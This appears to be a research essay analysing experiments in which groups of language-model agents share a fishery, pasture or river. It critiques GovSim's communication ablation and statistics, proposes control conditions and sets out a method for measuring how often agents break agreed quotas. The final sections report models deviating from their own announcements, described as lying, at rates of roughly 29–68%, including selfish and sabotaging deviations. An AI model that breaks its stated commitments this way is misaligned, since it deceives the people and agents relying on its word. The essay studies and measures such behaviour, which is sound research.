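When growth is predictable, agents can avoid renegotiating by agreeing on a rule instead of a number. The rule "everyone takes a tenth of the stock" is hardly longer than "everyone takes 10 tons", and it keeps the lake's stock steady at any level. The rule "everyone takes a fifth of whatever exceeds 50 tons" lets the stock recover. In Rehm's experiment, agents can write such rules as short computer programs, which run every round until the group repeals or amends them.

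That experiment also has a safeguard that can block the right quota. The program rejects any catch limit that would leave an agent, even with its savings, short of the seven units it needs. A group without savings therefore could not adopt the 6-ton limit that would refill a lake at 80.

### Whether the models can do the arithmetic

Piatti and colleagues tested the underlying skills separately from the game. They gave each model four kinds of problem, with 150 versions of each and no conversation, and compared its scores with how long its groups survived in the game. The R² in this table is the share of the variation in survival time between models that a straight-line fit to their test scores explains.

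| Task | R² with survival time |
|---|---|
| Predict next month's stock if every agent takes a given amount | 0.69 |
| Choose how much to harvest | 0.92 |
| Calculate the largest harvest per agent that keeps the stock from falling, given that all take the same amount | 0.76 |
| Calculate the same figure without being told that all take the same amount | 0.82 |

When choosing alone, each model picked a sustainable harvest at most 30% of the time, averaged over the three scenarios. GPT-4o averaged about 30%, with 53% in the fishery, 27% in the pasture and 9% at the river. A model listed as GPT-4 reached 66% in the fishery. Piatti and colleagues take the low averages as further evidence that agents need communication to reach sustainable norms.

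The R² of 0.92 is less informative than it looks because the test and survival time partly measure the same behaviour. The test question is the same one the agents face in the game, so a model that harvests too much from a full lake in the test will probably do the same in the first month, before the agents can talk.

The two threshold tests are more useful because they separate knowing the limit from respecting it. Llama-3-70B solved every fishery problem when the question mentioned equal harvests and 76% of them when it didn't. Yet it chose a sustainable harvest only 4% of the time, and its groups emptied the lake in the first month of every run. The model could calculate the limit when asked for it, but the harvest prompt only requires the agent to say how much it will take. If the agents had talked before the first harvest, one of them might have asked what the limit was.

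The correlations also can't establish that better arithmetic causes longer survival, because the models that calculated well were mostly larger and newer and may have been better at planning and negotiating too.

These tests don't measure whether agents are too cautious or whether they can restore a depleted resource. An agent that takes nothing passes the harvest test, because any amount from zero to the threshold counts as correct. In the threshold tests, the right answer for a lake at 80 tons is 8, so a model could get full marks without working out that each agent must drop to 6 to refill the lake.

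### What the agents talk about

Piatti and colleagues combined the eight types of utterance that GPT-4-turbo had labelled into three groups:

- Information covers sharing facts, identifying problems and proposing solutions.
- Negotiation covers persuasion, seeking consensus and expressing disagreement.
- Relational talk covers excusing one's behaviour and punishing others.

The paper's introduction puts negotiation at 62% of the dialogue, but the main text gives 54%, with 45% information and 1% relational talk. The unweighted average of the appendix figures for four models in three scenarios is also 62%. The 54% figure may come from weighting the conversations by length, but the paper does not explain the difference.

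Neither figure measures how much of the talk concerns quotas. Kate's turn contains an agreement with John, a proposed limit, a reason for it and a question to the group, but the classifier could assign it only one label. The turn counted as information if that label was "proposing solutions" and as negotiation if it was "seeking consensus". The classifier also received each utterance without the rest of the conversation, which would make a short reply such as "ten works for me" hard to interpret.

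The 72% agreement between GPT-4-turbo and a human reader is for the eight detailed types. Piatti and colleagues don't report agreement on the three broad groups, but it must be at least as high, since some disagreements will have been between types in the same group.

Groups that negotiated more did not reliably manage the resource better. Agents can spend a whole conversation seeking consensus on a quota that is too high. In the pasture, 74% of GPT-4-turbo's utterances were negotiation, but its groups lasted only two months in every run. Claude-3 Opus negotiated slightly less, at 66%, and its groups survived for 10.2 months on average.

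According to Piatti and colleagues, agents in most conversations settled on limits at or below the sustainable threshold, but they don't report how often this happened or how often anyone objected. Their tables combine disagreement, persuasion and consensus-seeking into one negotiation score, so a group that argued over every ton could score the same as one that agreed immediately.

### Who proposes and who decides

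In GovSim, any agent can propose a limit when it speaks, and there is no formal vote, so one capable agent can do the calculation for everyone. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* mixed agents running on DeepSeek-V3 with others running on GPT-4o-mini and concluded that stronger models can lead weaker ones to behave similarly. The weaker agents may have followed a proposal, or they may have copied the catches in the harvest report.

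Faulkner and colleagues have leaders propose policies. Four candidates each draft a policy before the harvest, and the other agents elect one of them. The winner's policy then appears in every agent's harvest prompt, but each agent still decides privately how much to take. The candidates' personalities range from altruistic to competitive. Altruistic candidates put the group's income first, while competitive ones aim to earn more than the others. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and each run lasted up to six rounds.

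Groups with elected leaders survived 128.6% longer than groups without leaders and harvested 55.4% more, but the groups also differed in other ways. In the eight-agent elected groups, half the members were candidates, some of whom were instructed to care about the group, while the leaderless groups had only neutral agents. The elected groups also had a policy before the first harvest. With twenty agents on GPT-4.1, every leaderless group emptied the resource at the first harvest, before its members could talk.

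The groups with one permanent leader allow a cleaner comparison, because they all received a policy before harvesting. Groups of eight GPT-4o agents told to be truthful lasted 5.8 rounds on average when led by a prosocial agent, which aims to maximise the group's reward. They lasted 1.1 rounds under a competitive leader and 1.9 rounds with no leader.

The competitive leader's catch explains only part of this. It averaged about 35 tons a round, so the other seven agents must have taken roughly 65 tons between them, or more than 9 each, when the sustainable amount was 6.25 each. A bad proposal may have encouraged them to overharvest, or they may have lacked a good one.

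Agents voted mostly for altruistic and prosocial candidates, and competitive candidates often received no votes. Even so, GPT-4o groups that elected their leaders harvested less in total than those with a permanent prosocial leader, 178.6 tons against 220.6. Faulkner and colleagues point out that the advantage of elections is that a group can replace a bad leader.

Rehm's agents set their own quotas by vote. After the harvest and discussion, each agent can propose one law. The program tests it on a copy of the game, and an agent whose law fails can revise it twice. The others then see a one-sentence summary and a list of the law's immediate effects, and a majority can enact it. Catch limits made up 46.6% of the 2,171 proposals and about two thirds of the enacted laws, with 35.4% of the proposed limits passing.

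The agents therefore turned down nearly two thirds of the proposed limits, which shows that models don't approve every plausible quota they are offered. Some of these rejections may not reflect disagreement, because several agents can propose similar limits in the same round and the group needs only one.

With the capacity constant at 100, the power to pass laws raised the share of runs that lasted to the end without starvation from 52.5% to 75.0%. The evidence is modest, with a p-value of 0.035 before correcting for the study's six comparisons and 0.211 after.

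The effect also varied by model. Claude Haiku 4.5 went from zero such runs out of five to four, while Mistral Small 4 went from three to one. The agents could talk in both conditions, so Haiku probably improved because it could make limits binding, not because discussion got better.

### When an equal split is not the answer

GovSim's five agents have identical roles and rights, so dividing the limit by five is the natural solution. The limit doesn't always divide evenly, because harvests are in whole tons. With 75 tons in the lake, the group can take 37 without reducing the stock. If each agent takes 7, two tons are left over, and the agents have to decide who gets them or leave them in the lake.

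An earlier breach creates a bigger problem. If one agent took 20 tons in the first month and the others took 10 each, an equal quota of 6 tons, set to let the lake refill, leaves that agent 10 tons ahead. Even if the offender takes nothing in the second month and the others share all 30 tons, each of them will have 17.5 tons, still less than the offender's 20, so full compensation would take longer than one month.

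The agents in the 2024 runs seldom bargained for a larger share. Piatti and colleagues report that agents that had caught more than the others usually avoided the subject instead of arguing that they deserved more.

Agents with different personalities take different amounts. In one set of Faulkner and colleagues' GPT-4o groups, competitive candidates took an average of 11.5 tons per round and individualistic ones 7.3, while altruistic and prosocial candidates each took about 4.7. The total can still look sustainable, but only because some agents leave fish for others to catch. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* builds inequality into the rules by giving one agent the right to take everything left in the pool, so the others can't secure their shares just by agreeing on them.

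An equal split is sometimes the worst available choice. In Rehm's harshest version, the lake's capacity falls to 56 tons, which yields 28 tons a round. Each agent needs 7 tons, so this is exactly enough for four of the five agents. An equal split gives each agent only 5.6 tons, and without savings all five starve.

One solution is to share the catch unequally and make up the difference from a common fund. When Rehm gave groups a fund of 100 units at the start, the share of runs that finished without starvation rose from 2.5% to 27.5%. In ten of the eleven successful runs, all five agents survived.

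The other way is to remove someone from the group, and agents often proposed this. But when the ballot preview showed who would be removed, only 1.6% of such laws passed. Rehm then took one removal law from a run and varied how the ballot presented it. Approval was 8.3% when the removal was immediate and the ballot named the agent, but 54.7% when the removal would happen later and the ballot named nobody. Agents' support for an unequal division may therefore depend heavily on whether they can see who will lose by it.

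## Taking the talk away and measuring the difference

In a group that can't talk, no agent can propose a quota. Each agent must choose its harvest from its own arithmetic and what it can infer from the stock. If such groups did as well as talking ones, negotiation would have little effect on the outcome.

Piatti and colleagues tested the effect of removing communication on four of their fifteen models: GPT-4o, GPT-4-turbo, Claude-3 Opus and Qwen-110B. Only these models' groups had lasted the full year in more than 10% of runs. The researchers ran each model without communication in the lake, pasture and river scenarios, and compared the results with their earlier runs with communication. They found that agents without communication tend to overuse the resource "by 22%", and in their abstract they describe successful communication as "critical for achieving cooperation in these cases".

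### The twelve comparisons

| Scenario | Model | Months survived, with talk | Months survived, no talk | Over-usage, with talk | Over-usage, no talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake | GPT-4o | 12.00 | 12.00 | 0.35% | 31.67% |
| Lake | GPT-4-turbo | 12.00 | 12.00 | 0.51% | 11.33% |
| Lake | Claude-3 Opus | 9.60 | 10.50 | 18.79% | 38.89% |
| Lake | Qwen-110B | 6.60 | 10.20 | 28.51% | 25.67% |
| Pasture | GPT-4o | 6.60 | 4.00 | 24.61% | 57.73% |
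| Pasture | GPT-4-turbo | 2.00 | 2.80 | 35.11% | 73.67% |
| Pasture | Claude-3 Opus | 10.20 | 2.33 | 9.86% | 79.17% |
| Pasture | Qwen-110B | 3.20 | 4.40 | 56.55% | 25.33% |
| River | GPT-4o | 9.20 | 2.40 | 7.57% | 54.00% |
| River | GPT-4-turbo | 5.80 | 2.80 | 11.39% | 38.00% |
| River | Claude-3 Opus | 1.00 | 3.83 | 34.46% | 51.06% |
| River | Qwen-110B | 3.60 | 3.00 | 55.83% | 53.67% |

The paper labels the GPT-4-turbo rows "GPT-4", but their figures for the runs with talk are GPT-4-turbo's, and the text names that model too.

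Averaged over the twelve rows, over-usage rises from 23.6% with talk to 45.0% without it. The 22% is therefore a difference in percentage points. The relative increase is about 90%.

The paper's introduction puts the figure at 21%, and both numbers can be right. The simple average of the twelve differences is 21.4 points. But Claude-3 Opus's groups that couldn't communicate survived an average of 2.33 months in the pasture, which is impossible with five runs measured in whole months. Six runs could produce that average and the model's other two averages without communication. If Claude-3 Opus had six runs and every run counts equally, the difference is 21.9 points.

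Over-usage was higher without talk in nine rows. The three exceptions all belong to Qwen-110B, whose over-usage in the pasture fell by more than half when its agents could not talk. Negotiation made up only 20% of its utterances in the pasture, against 66% to 79% for the other models. This low share can't be the whole explanation, because at the lake 66% of Qwen-110B's utterances were negotiation and its silent groups still lasted longer than its talking ones.

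Piatti and colleagues report a p-value below 0.001 for the overall rise, but they don't say what they counted as an independent observation. This matters because runs of the same model in the same scenario tend to resemble each other. A paired t-test on the twelve rows gives a p-value of about 0.02, and the same test on the four models' averages gives about 0.16. So there is fairly good evidence that the two sets of runs differed, but four models are too few to show that another model would behave the same way.

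### A flaw in the over-usage figures

Part of the rise may come from how the researchers calculated over-usage. The measure should be a share of harvest decisions, and each of the five agents makes one decision a month. GPT-4o's groups lasted twelve months in every lake run, so each condition contains 300 decisions. The figure without communication, 31.67%, is 95 out of 300. But the figure with communication, 0.35%, is impossible, because one decision in 300 would be 0.33% and two would be 0.67%.

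The same is true of GPT-4-turbo at the lake, where 11.33% is 34 out of 300 but 0.51% matches no whole number of decisions. On the river, the Claude-3 Opus groups that could talk all collapsed in the first month, after 25 decisions in total, so their over-usage should be a multiple of 4%, but the table gives 34.46%.

All twelve figures from runs without communication are consistent with a denominator that counts only harvests, so the figures from runs with communication probably have a larger one. Claude-3 Haiku's puzzling score of 35.71%, from runs that ended in the first month, equals 5 divided by 14. If all five agents overharvested but the calculation also counted nine other logged actions, such as messages, the score would be 35.71% instead of the true 100%.

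*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* reran the fishery, and its results point to the same conclusion. Llama-2-7B's groups emptied the lake in the first month in both studies, but their over-usage was 45.08% in the original and 100% in the rerun.

If the calculation diluted only the talking figures, it made talk look more effective than it was. With fourteen logged actions a month instead of five, the talking figures would need to be multiplied by 2.8 to correct for this, and only five of the nine rises would remain. The dilution can't have been that large everywhere, because multiplying by 2.8 would put two of Qwen-110B's figures above 100%.

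Some of the increases are too large for dilution to explain. Without talk, GPT-4o's over-usage was 90 times as high at the lake and 7 times as high on the river. GPT-4-turbo's was 22 times as high at the lake, and Claude-3 Opus's was 8 times as high in the pasture. Removing talk therefore probably increased over-usage in these cases, but the 22-point average is not a reliable estimate of the effect, and a reliable one would require recalculating both columns from the logs.

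The results from the silent groups show that a harvest counts as excessive when it exceeds one agent's share of the group's limit. GPT-4o's silent groups at the lake averaged 19 excessive harvests in twelve months. If the threshold were the whole group's limit, which is half the stock, at least one run would have had two such harvests in the same month, and they would have emptied the lake. The measure therefore counts a harvest of 11 tons from a full lake the same as one of 60.

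### Where silent groups collapsed

Survival time doesn't depend on that denominator, but the result is less clear. Groups lasted longer without talk in five rows of the table, lasted longer with talk in five, and reached the maximum either way in two. On average, silent groups lasted about one month less (p = 0.109). Their efficiency was 4 points lower (p = 0.398), and each agent's total gain was 4 units lower. Only the 4% drop in equality was statistically significant (p < 0.001).

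The results differ greatly between scenarios, which the averages don't show. Piatti and colleagues don't report survival rates for the runs without communication, but their means and standard deviations are enough to work them out. At the lake, for example, Qwen-110B's groups lasted 10.2 months on average without communication, with a standard deviation of 3.6. Five runs can produce those figures only if four lasted twelve months and one lasted three.

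| Scenario | Runs that lasted the year, with talk | Runs that lasted the year, no talk |
|---|---|---|
| Lake | 15 of 20 | 18 of 21 |
| Pasture | 5 of 20 | 0 of 21 |
| River | 4 of 20 | 0 of 21 |

In the lake scenario, silent groups survived at least as often as talking ones. In the other two scenarios, none of the 42 silent runs lasted the year, while 9 of the 40 runs with talk did. If the runs were independent, chance would produce a split this uneven about one time in a thousand. They are not fully independent, since four of the nine successes were Claude-3 Opus's pasture runs, but every model had at least one success.

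This pattern would make sense if talk helped mainly when an agent was likely to choose an unsustainable harvest by itself. In the test where each model chose a harvest alone, Claude-3 Opus picked a sustainable amount 35% of the time at the lake, 13% in the pasture and 10% on the river. GPT-4o also scored highest at the lake and lowest on the river. When agents can talk, one that understands the pasture can explain it to four that don't. But a failure of coordination could also explain the pattern, because agents who misunderstand a scenario in different ways will choose different amounts.

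Talk may still have changed how the agents shared the lake. GPT-4o agents exceeded their share in almost a third of their decisions when they could not talk, and almost never when they could. The stock never collapsed even without talk, so other agents must have taken less than their share, or the group must have cut back in later months. Talk may therefore have made catches steadier and more equal, with little effect on whether the fish survived.

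### A difference that talk cannot explain

Claude-3 Opus's result on the river suggests that the two conditions differed in more than talk. In every run with talk, its agents used up the clean water in the first month. The first discussion comes after the first harvest, so these groups never had a conversation that could affect their survival. If talk were the only difference, the silent groups should have failed just as quickly, but they lasted 3.83 months on average, and the standard deviation implies that at least five of the six got past the first month.

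One possible cause is the wording of the rules. The fishery instructions mention the discussions that follow each harvest. If the researchers deleted that mention for the silent runs, agents in the silent and talking runs read different instructions before their first choice. An agent that expects a discussion might take more at first and plan to agree on a limit later.

Chance is another possible explanation. Piatti and colleagues set the models' temperature to zero, which makes a model choose its most likely next word each time, but they acknowledge some randomness remained. Still, it would take unusual luck for all five talking groups to fail in the first month and at least five of the six silent groups to survive it.

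Anyone running an ablation can check for this problem by comparing the first harvests in the two conditions. These harvests should be similar because no agent has spoken yet. If they differ, something besides the conversation has changed.

### What else may have gone with the conversation

The silent agents may also have lost the harvest report, which normally opens the group chat. Piatti and colleagues don't say whether they kept the report when there was no discussion, but the released code should show this.

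A silent group could do better or worse without the report. *The Role of Information in Governing the Commons* (Janssen, 2013) describes laboratory experiments that varied how much people knew about one another's actions. Participants with more information depleted the resource faster in the first round. But when participants could communicate, limiting the information made it harder for them to develop effective arrangements. If models behave similarly, knowing who took too much might hurt a group that can't talk and help one that can.

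Removing the conversation may also have removed the notes that agents write after each discussion. The silent agents would then have had one less chance each month to put a plan into words. Some models might harvest more carefully just because they have written a plan, even if nobody else reads it.

The choice of models creates a different bias. Piatti and colleagues selected the four models because they had done well when agents could talk, then used those same runs as the condition with talk. Qwen-110B qualified with three successful runs out of fifteen, while GPT-4 had one and did not qualify. A model that passes the threshold partly by luck will tend to do worse in its next set of runs, whether or not its agents can talk. New runs in both conditions would remove this bias.

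Leaving out the weakest models made sense, because groups that empty the resource in the first month never get to use the discussion. But GPT-4's groups lasted 3.9 months on average, long enough for several conversations. Including models like it could have shown whether talk helps struggling groups, which is harder to learn from models that already do fairly well.

The experiment was also too small to detect a moderate effect on survival. Over the three scenarios, 24 of 60 runs with communication lasted the year, compared with 18 of 63 without it. If the true rates were 40% and 29%, an experiment would need about 270 runs in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At the 2024 price of about $5 for a GPT-4o run, that would have cost roughly $1,350 per condition, whereas Piatti and colleagues spent $1,500 on commercial models for their whole study.

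### What "critical" can mean here

A summary of GovSim on the research site of EuroSafeAI, hosted by the University of Toronto, lists "Communication is critical" among the key findings. The paper's abstract is more careful and limits the claim to "these cases". Even so, "critical" fairly describes communication only at the pasture and the river, where no silent group lasted the year, whereas 18 of 21 silent groups did at the lake.

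Qwen-110B's groups survived longer on average without talk, so the results also don't show that every capable model benefits from it. They don't show that promises matter either, because silencing the agents removes shared calculation and coordination as well as promises.

Public messages also increased cooperation among newer models in the public goods experiment by Seyedin and colleagues. A public goods game has no stock for the players to misjudge, so the messages can't have helped them by letting them work out a sustainable harvest. Together, the two experiments suggest that talk can help in more than one way, but the size of the effect in one game doesn't predict its size in the other.

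### What happens when agents know the limit

GovSim's hint experiment gave agents the sustainable amount and kept the discussion phase, so it gives some idea of how much the missing calculation mattered. Piatti and colleagues ran it on three of the four ablation models, omitting Claude-3 Opus because of its cost. Together with the ablation, this provides three conditions for the same three models, with 45 runs per condition across the three scenarios.

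| Condition | Average survival time | Runs that lasted the year |
|---|---|---|
| No talk, no hint | 6.0 months | 14 of 45 |
| Talk, no hint | 6.8 months | 17 of 45 |
| Talk and hint | 11.8 months | 42 of 45 |

Talk alone extended the groups' survival by less than a month, and the hint added another five months. Qwen-110B changed the most. Its groups did no better with talk than without it, but with both talk and the hint they lasted the full year in all fifteen runs. These models seem to have been willing to limit their harvests once they knew the right amount, but they often failed to work it out in conversation.

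The fourth combination, a hint without talk, is missing. If silent groups with the hint also lasted nearly twelve months, talk would have added little to survival once the agents knew the limit. If they did much worse, the agents would need to discuss the limit even after learning it.

With the hint, agents could converge completely. In the five lake runs that the paper labels GPT-4, which appear to come from GPT-4-turbo, every agent took exactly 10 tons every month. The agents no longer had to calculate anything, but they also had no competing proposals to choose between.

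Piatti and colleagues meant the hint to encourage universalization, the moral test of asking what would happen if everyone acted the same way. Silverio et al. (2026) confirmed in *Reproducibility Study* that the hint helps, but they attribute most of the improvement to the number it contains. When they tried other kinds of social reasoning, prompts with explicit numbers consistently did better than abstract ethical ones, which leave the agent to work out how much counts as overfishing.

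According to van Erven et al. (2025), in *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, older models benefit significantly from explicit limits, while newer ones cope better when the limits are only implicit. They also found that models trained for reasoning did better than general-purpose models of similar size. Silverio et al. report that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a small reasoning model, could sustain the resource, although Piatti and colleagues had found that only the largest models could.

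If agents can work out the limit alone, they have less to gain from talking in an easy scenario, so a new ablation with such models might show a smaller effect on survival than the 2024 ablation did. It would also test coordination and commitment better, because fewer groups would fail through bad arithmetic.

### What mixed groups suggest about talk

*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* gives some indirect evidence from mixed groups, though it has no condition without discussion. Groups made up only of GPT-4o-mini agents emptied the lake in the first month. When one GPT-4o-mini agent joined four DeepSeek-V3 agents, it overfished at first but cut its catch after the discussion, and the group lasted the year in every run. With two GPT-4o-mini agents and three DeepSeek-V3 agents, only one run in three lasted that long.

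The study attributes the change to communication. In one conversation, a DeepSeek-V3 agent proposed 10 tons each and the GPT-4o-mini agent accepted, but the harvest report or the shrunken stock could also have led the GPT-4o-mini agent to cut its catch.

Talk was not enough to sustain the lake when the four stronger agents ran on GPT-4-turbo. In the same study, all-GPT-4-turbo groups harvested with perfect efficiency for twelve months. With one GPT-4o-mini agent among them, they lasted only 3.7 months on average, even though that agent reduced its catch after talking. The DeepSeek-V3 groups recovered from a similar start, and the stronger agents sometimes took less than their share to prevent a collapse. GPT-4-turbo agents may have been better at keeping the lake full than at restoring it once depleted.

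### Controls that would separate the explanations

Talk could help agents calculate the limit, give them a common number, or get them to make promises. A better experiment would remove these one at a time. The table shows the results to expect in several control conditions if talk worked in only one of these ways.

| Control condition | If talk helps through calculation | If it helps through a common number | If it helps through promises |
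|---|---|---|---|
| One quota stated, no talk | As good as talk | As good as talk | Worse than talk |
| Two workable quotas stated, no talk | As good as talk | Worse than talk | Worse than talk |
| Harvest report, no talk | Little better than silence | Better, if agents copy one another | Little better than silence |
| Talk on an irrelevant subject | No better than silence | No better than silence | No better than silence |
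| Talk withdrawn, then the stock falls to 80 tons | Agents can work out a lower quota | Agents choose different quotas | Agents still take the 10 tons they promised |

The first two conditions are easy to build from GovSim's hint. In a month with 80 tons in the lake, the first would tell every agent that a quota of 6 tons each refills the lake. The second would add that 8 tons each holds the stock steady, without recommending either quota. Agents wouldn't need to calculate in either condition, but in the second they would have to guess which quota the others will choose. The experimenter would have to update the numbers every month.

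At a full lake, this test would be weak because 10 tons each is an obvious choice. A shared-house scenario in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* might suit it better. There the agents have to remove trash before the house becomes unlivable, and they sometimes discussed taking turns, which they never did at the lake. The study reports that they didn't always follow the rota. But a silent group would have trouble setting one up, since five agents who independently decide to take turns still don't know who goes first.

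In the report-only condition, the program would add each agent's catch to everyone's memory and skip the conversation. Any improvement over complete silence would come from the report alone.

Having the agents talk about something irrelevant controls for the extra text, the monthly note-taking and any effect of friendly conversation. They could plan a village festival, for example, in messages of about the usual length. The program would have to block messages about harvests, because the agents might start discussing fish again. If groups that discussed the festival outlasted silent ones, some of the benefit of ordinary talk would come from something other than quotas. This is worth checking because Lorè and colleagues found that filler text steadied some small models.

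The last condition tests how much of an agreement remains once the agents can no longer talk. They could talk for the first three months and then harvest in silence for nine. As long as the lake stays full, a group that has settled on 10 tons each can succeed by repeating that number, whether or not its agents understand the calculation behind it. The experimenter could therefore lower the stock to 80 tons in month 6. Agents that understand the calculation can reduce their catch, but if every agent keeps its promise to take 10 tons, the group will empty the lake.

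In this condition, the original agreement has to stay in every agent's prompt. Otherwise, if catches rose after the talking stopped, it would be unclear whether the agents had become less committed to the agreement or no longer had its text.

It would also help to have one agent choose all five harvests. A single planner doesn't have to coordinate with anyone or keep any promises, so its results show how well the model can calculate. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness"* (Garcia et al., 2025) found that a single agent could often match the results of several negotiating agents in a negotiation benchmark. If a lone planner also emptied the pasture, the problem would lie in the model's understanding of the scenario. If it sustained the pasture while five silent copies of the same model destroyed it, the copies would have failed to coordinate or to restrain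 themselves.

None of these conditions isolates the effect of promising. To test it, the mayor could announce a quota of 10 tons to two groups at the same point in the run. In the first group nobody replies, while in the second each agent publicly says it will take 10 tons. If the second group exceeds the quota less often, it is probably because its members made a promise or heard the others make one. A third group, whose members write their answers privately, would help separate these two effects.

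## Checking whether agreements are kept

A promise restrains an agent only if the agent keeps it, so an experimenter needs to know how often agents keep their promises. GovSim's six measures cover how much the agents harvest and how long the resource lasts, but not what the agents agreed to take. The logs contain both the conversations and the harvests, so an experimenter can compare what the agents agreed to take with what they took.

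### From a conversation to a breach rate

The comparison takes five steps:

1. Read each discussion without looking at the next harvest. Write down any quota, the months it covers and the agents that accepted it.
2. Check whether the quota appears in each agent's notes.
3. Subtract the quota from the amount each agent asks for at the next harvest.
4. Count the requests above the quota, which are the breaches, and record their size. Record requests below the quota separately.
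5. Note which agent breaks the agreement first and what the others harvest in the following months.

The first step needs the most judgement. The harvests should stay hidden at this stage, because a reader who already knows that Luke took 20 tons may decide that his vague reply was never an acceptance. Some agents may not have spoken at all, so it is safest to calculate the breach rate twice, once for agents that explicitly accepted the quota and once for everyone who heard it. If the group agreed only on a total, as with Kate's limit of 40 tons, the individual quota of 8 tons is the reader's inference and should be marked as such.

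An agent can't break an agreement it never heard about. In one GovSim experiment, Piatti and colleagues added a selfish newcomer to a group that had already fished together for three months. The newcomer knew nothing of the group's history, so its first large catch violated the group's norm but didn't break any promise it had made.

After the discussion, the experimenter can also have a copy of each agent read the conversation and state the quota it accepted. Unlike a human participant, who would have to be asked directly, the original agent never sees the question and so can't be reminded of its promise by it.

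The third step uses the amount requested because the catch can understate how much an agent tried to take. When the lake doesn't have enough fish, an agent that asked for 60 tons may receive only 20. The agents' memories record both numbers, but the mayor announces only the catch.

Write w for the amount an agent asks for and q for the quota it accepted. Its departure from the agreement is

d = w − q,

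and the breach rate is the share of decisions with d above zero, among all decisions that an accepted quota covers. Suppose five agents accept 10 tons each and then ask for 10, 10, 10, 8 and 14. The breach rate is 20% and the one breach is 4 tons. The average departure is only 0.4 tons, because one agent's restraint cancels half of another's excess, so an average alone would make the agreement look almost perfectly kept.

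In a run of twelve months, at most 55 of the 60 decisions can count, because the first harvest comes before any talk. A group that empties the lake in month 2 contributes only five. If the experimenter pools all decisions, the groups with the most destructive breaches will barely affect the result, so it is better to calculate a rate for each run and then average those rates.

The fifth step can't show by itself that one breach causes another. If Luke takes 14 tons in March and Kate does the same in April, she may be following him, but she may also have lost the quota from her notes or reacted to the smaller stock. To find out, the experimenter could replace Luke with a script that takes 14 tons in March in half the runs and 10 in the rest. If the other agents break the agreement more often in the runs where the script takes 14, its breach is causing the additional ones.

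A quota written as a law in computer code needs no interpretation. The agents in Rehm's fishery can also attach penalties to excessive catches. A penalty makes a breach less rewarding, so an agent that obeys such a law might still break a promise with no penalty attached.

### Why over-usage is not a breach rate

Over-usage compares a harvest with what the resource can sustain, while a breach rate compares it with the quota the agent accepted. When five agents share a full lake, the two measures can give opposite results.

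| Quota each agent accepted | Each agent's harvest | Breach? | Above 10 tons, one agent's sustainable share? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | No | No |
| 15 | 15 | No | Yes |
| 8 | 10 | Yes | No |
| 10 | 14 | Yes | Yes |

The group with a quota of 15 tons keeps its agreement and empties the lake in the second month. In the group with a quota of 8 tons, every agent exceeds the quota, but the lake refills and the group earns the most it can sustainably earn. The over-usage score therefore doesn't measure whether agents keep their agreements, because it can be low when they often exceed a cautious quota and high when they all stay within a quota that is too large.

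The 2024 results are therefore limited evidence that agents keep their agreements. GPT-4o groups that could communicate almost never overused the lake, but if their members had agreed to take 6 tons each and then taken 8, the over-usage measure would not have counted the violation.

### What models do with an announcement

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested directly whether models do what they have announced. They used nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, in six single-round games with three, four or five players. In the prompt, the researchers told each model what it and the other players had publicly announced, then asked what it would actually do. They covered every possible combination of announcements, counting strategically equivalent combinations as one. They asked each question five times and used the most common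 answer.

Any difference between announcement and action counted as a lie. By that measure, the models lied in 56.6% of scenarios on average, ranging from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash. The number of players changed the average by only about one percentage point.

These rates should be compared with the rate expected by chance. In three of the games the model chooses between two actions, and in the other three it picks a whole number from 0 to 5. The scenarios include each possible announcement equally often, so a model that ignored its own announcement would still match it half the time in the first three games and a sixth of the time in the others. Its average lying rate over the six games would be 66.7%.

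GPT-5-mini's rate was 66.7% at every group size. Its own announcement seems to have had no influence on it. The announcement had a small influence on the average model.

Shi and colleagues sorted the lies by the effect each would have if the other players did what they had announced. They then calculated how often a model told each kind of lie when the scenario allowed it.

| Category | Effect on the agent's own payoff | Effect on the group | Rate where possible |
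|---|---|---|---|
| Win-win | Higher | Better or unchanged | 72.9% |
| Selfish | Higher | Worse | 38.4% |
| Altruistic | Lower or unchanged | Better | 27.7% |
| Sabotaging | Lower or unchanged | Worse or unchanged | 19.3% |

The models took a profitable opportunity about twice as often when it did not hurt the group than when it did. Part of that gap may reflect differences between the games rather than concern for others, because the selfish opportunities were mostly in two games, the public goods game and one about diners who split a bill.

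### The commons game

One of the six games is a small commons dilemma in which each fisher catches between 0 and 5 fish. If the total exceeds three fish per fisher, the lake collapses and everyone gets nothing. Otherwise, each fisher keeps its catch. The paper's measure of group welfare for this game is 1 if the lake survives and 0 if it collapses.

With three fishers the limit is 9, and the categories work as follows when one fisher departs from its announcement.

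| Announced catches | Actual catch of the first fisher | Total | Its earnings, compared with keeping its word | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2 | 5 | 9 | 5 instead of 2 | Win-win |
| 2, 2, 2 | 1 | 5 | 1 instead of 2 | Sabotaging |
| 3, 3, 3 | 4 | 10 | 0 instead of 3 | Sabotaging |
| 2, 4, 4 | 1 | 9 | 1 instead of 0 | Win-win |

If three fishers each announce a catch of 2, one of them can take 5 without pushing the total past the limit, and the others still get their 2 fish each. But if all three reason this way, the total is 15 and they all get nothing. If each announces 3 instead, even one extra fish leaves them all with nothing.

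The second row shows a weakness in the labels. A fisher that takes one fish fewer than it announced harms only itself, but its action gets the same label as depleting the lake.

Averaging the paper's results over the nine models gives these shares of all scenarios in the commons game:

| Result | 3 fishers | 4 fishers | 5 fishers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any lie | 68% | 68% | 69% |
| Win-win | 39% | 33% | 36% |
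| Selfish | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Altruistic | 4% | 3% | 6% |
| Sabotaging | 25% | 27% | 27% |

A model that ignored its announcement would still match it in one scenario out of six, so the baseline lying rate is 83.3%. GPT-5-mini lied in 83% of scenarios at every group size, and GPT-5 lied in 78% to 83%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lied in 52% to 59% and Qwen3-30B in 38% to 42%, so their announcements did affect what they caught.

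The selfish lies reported among four fishers are impossible under the paper's own definitions. A fisher earns more only if the lake survives, and if the lake survives, the group's welfare can't have fallen. Some of the scenarios must therefore be in the wrong category.

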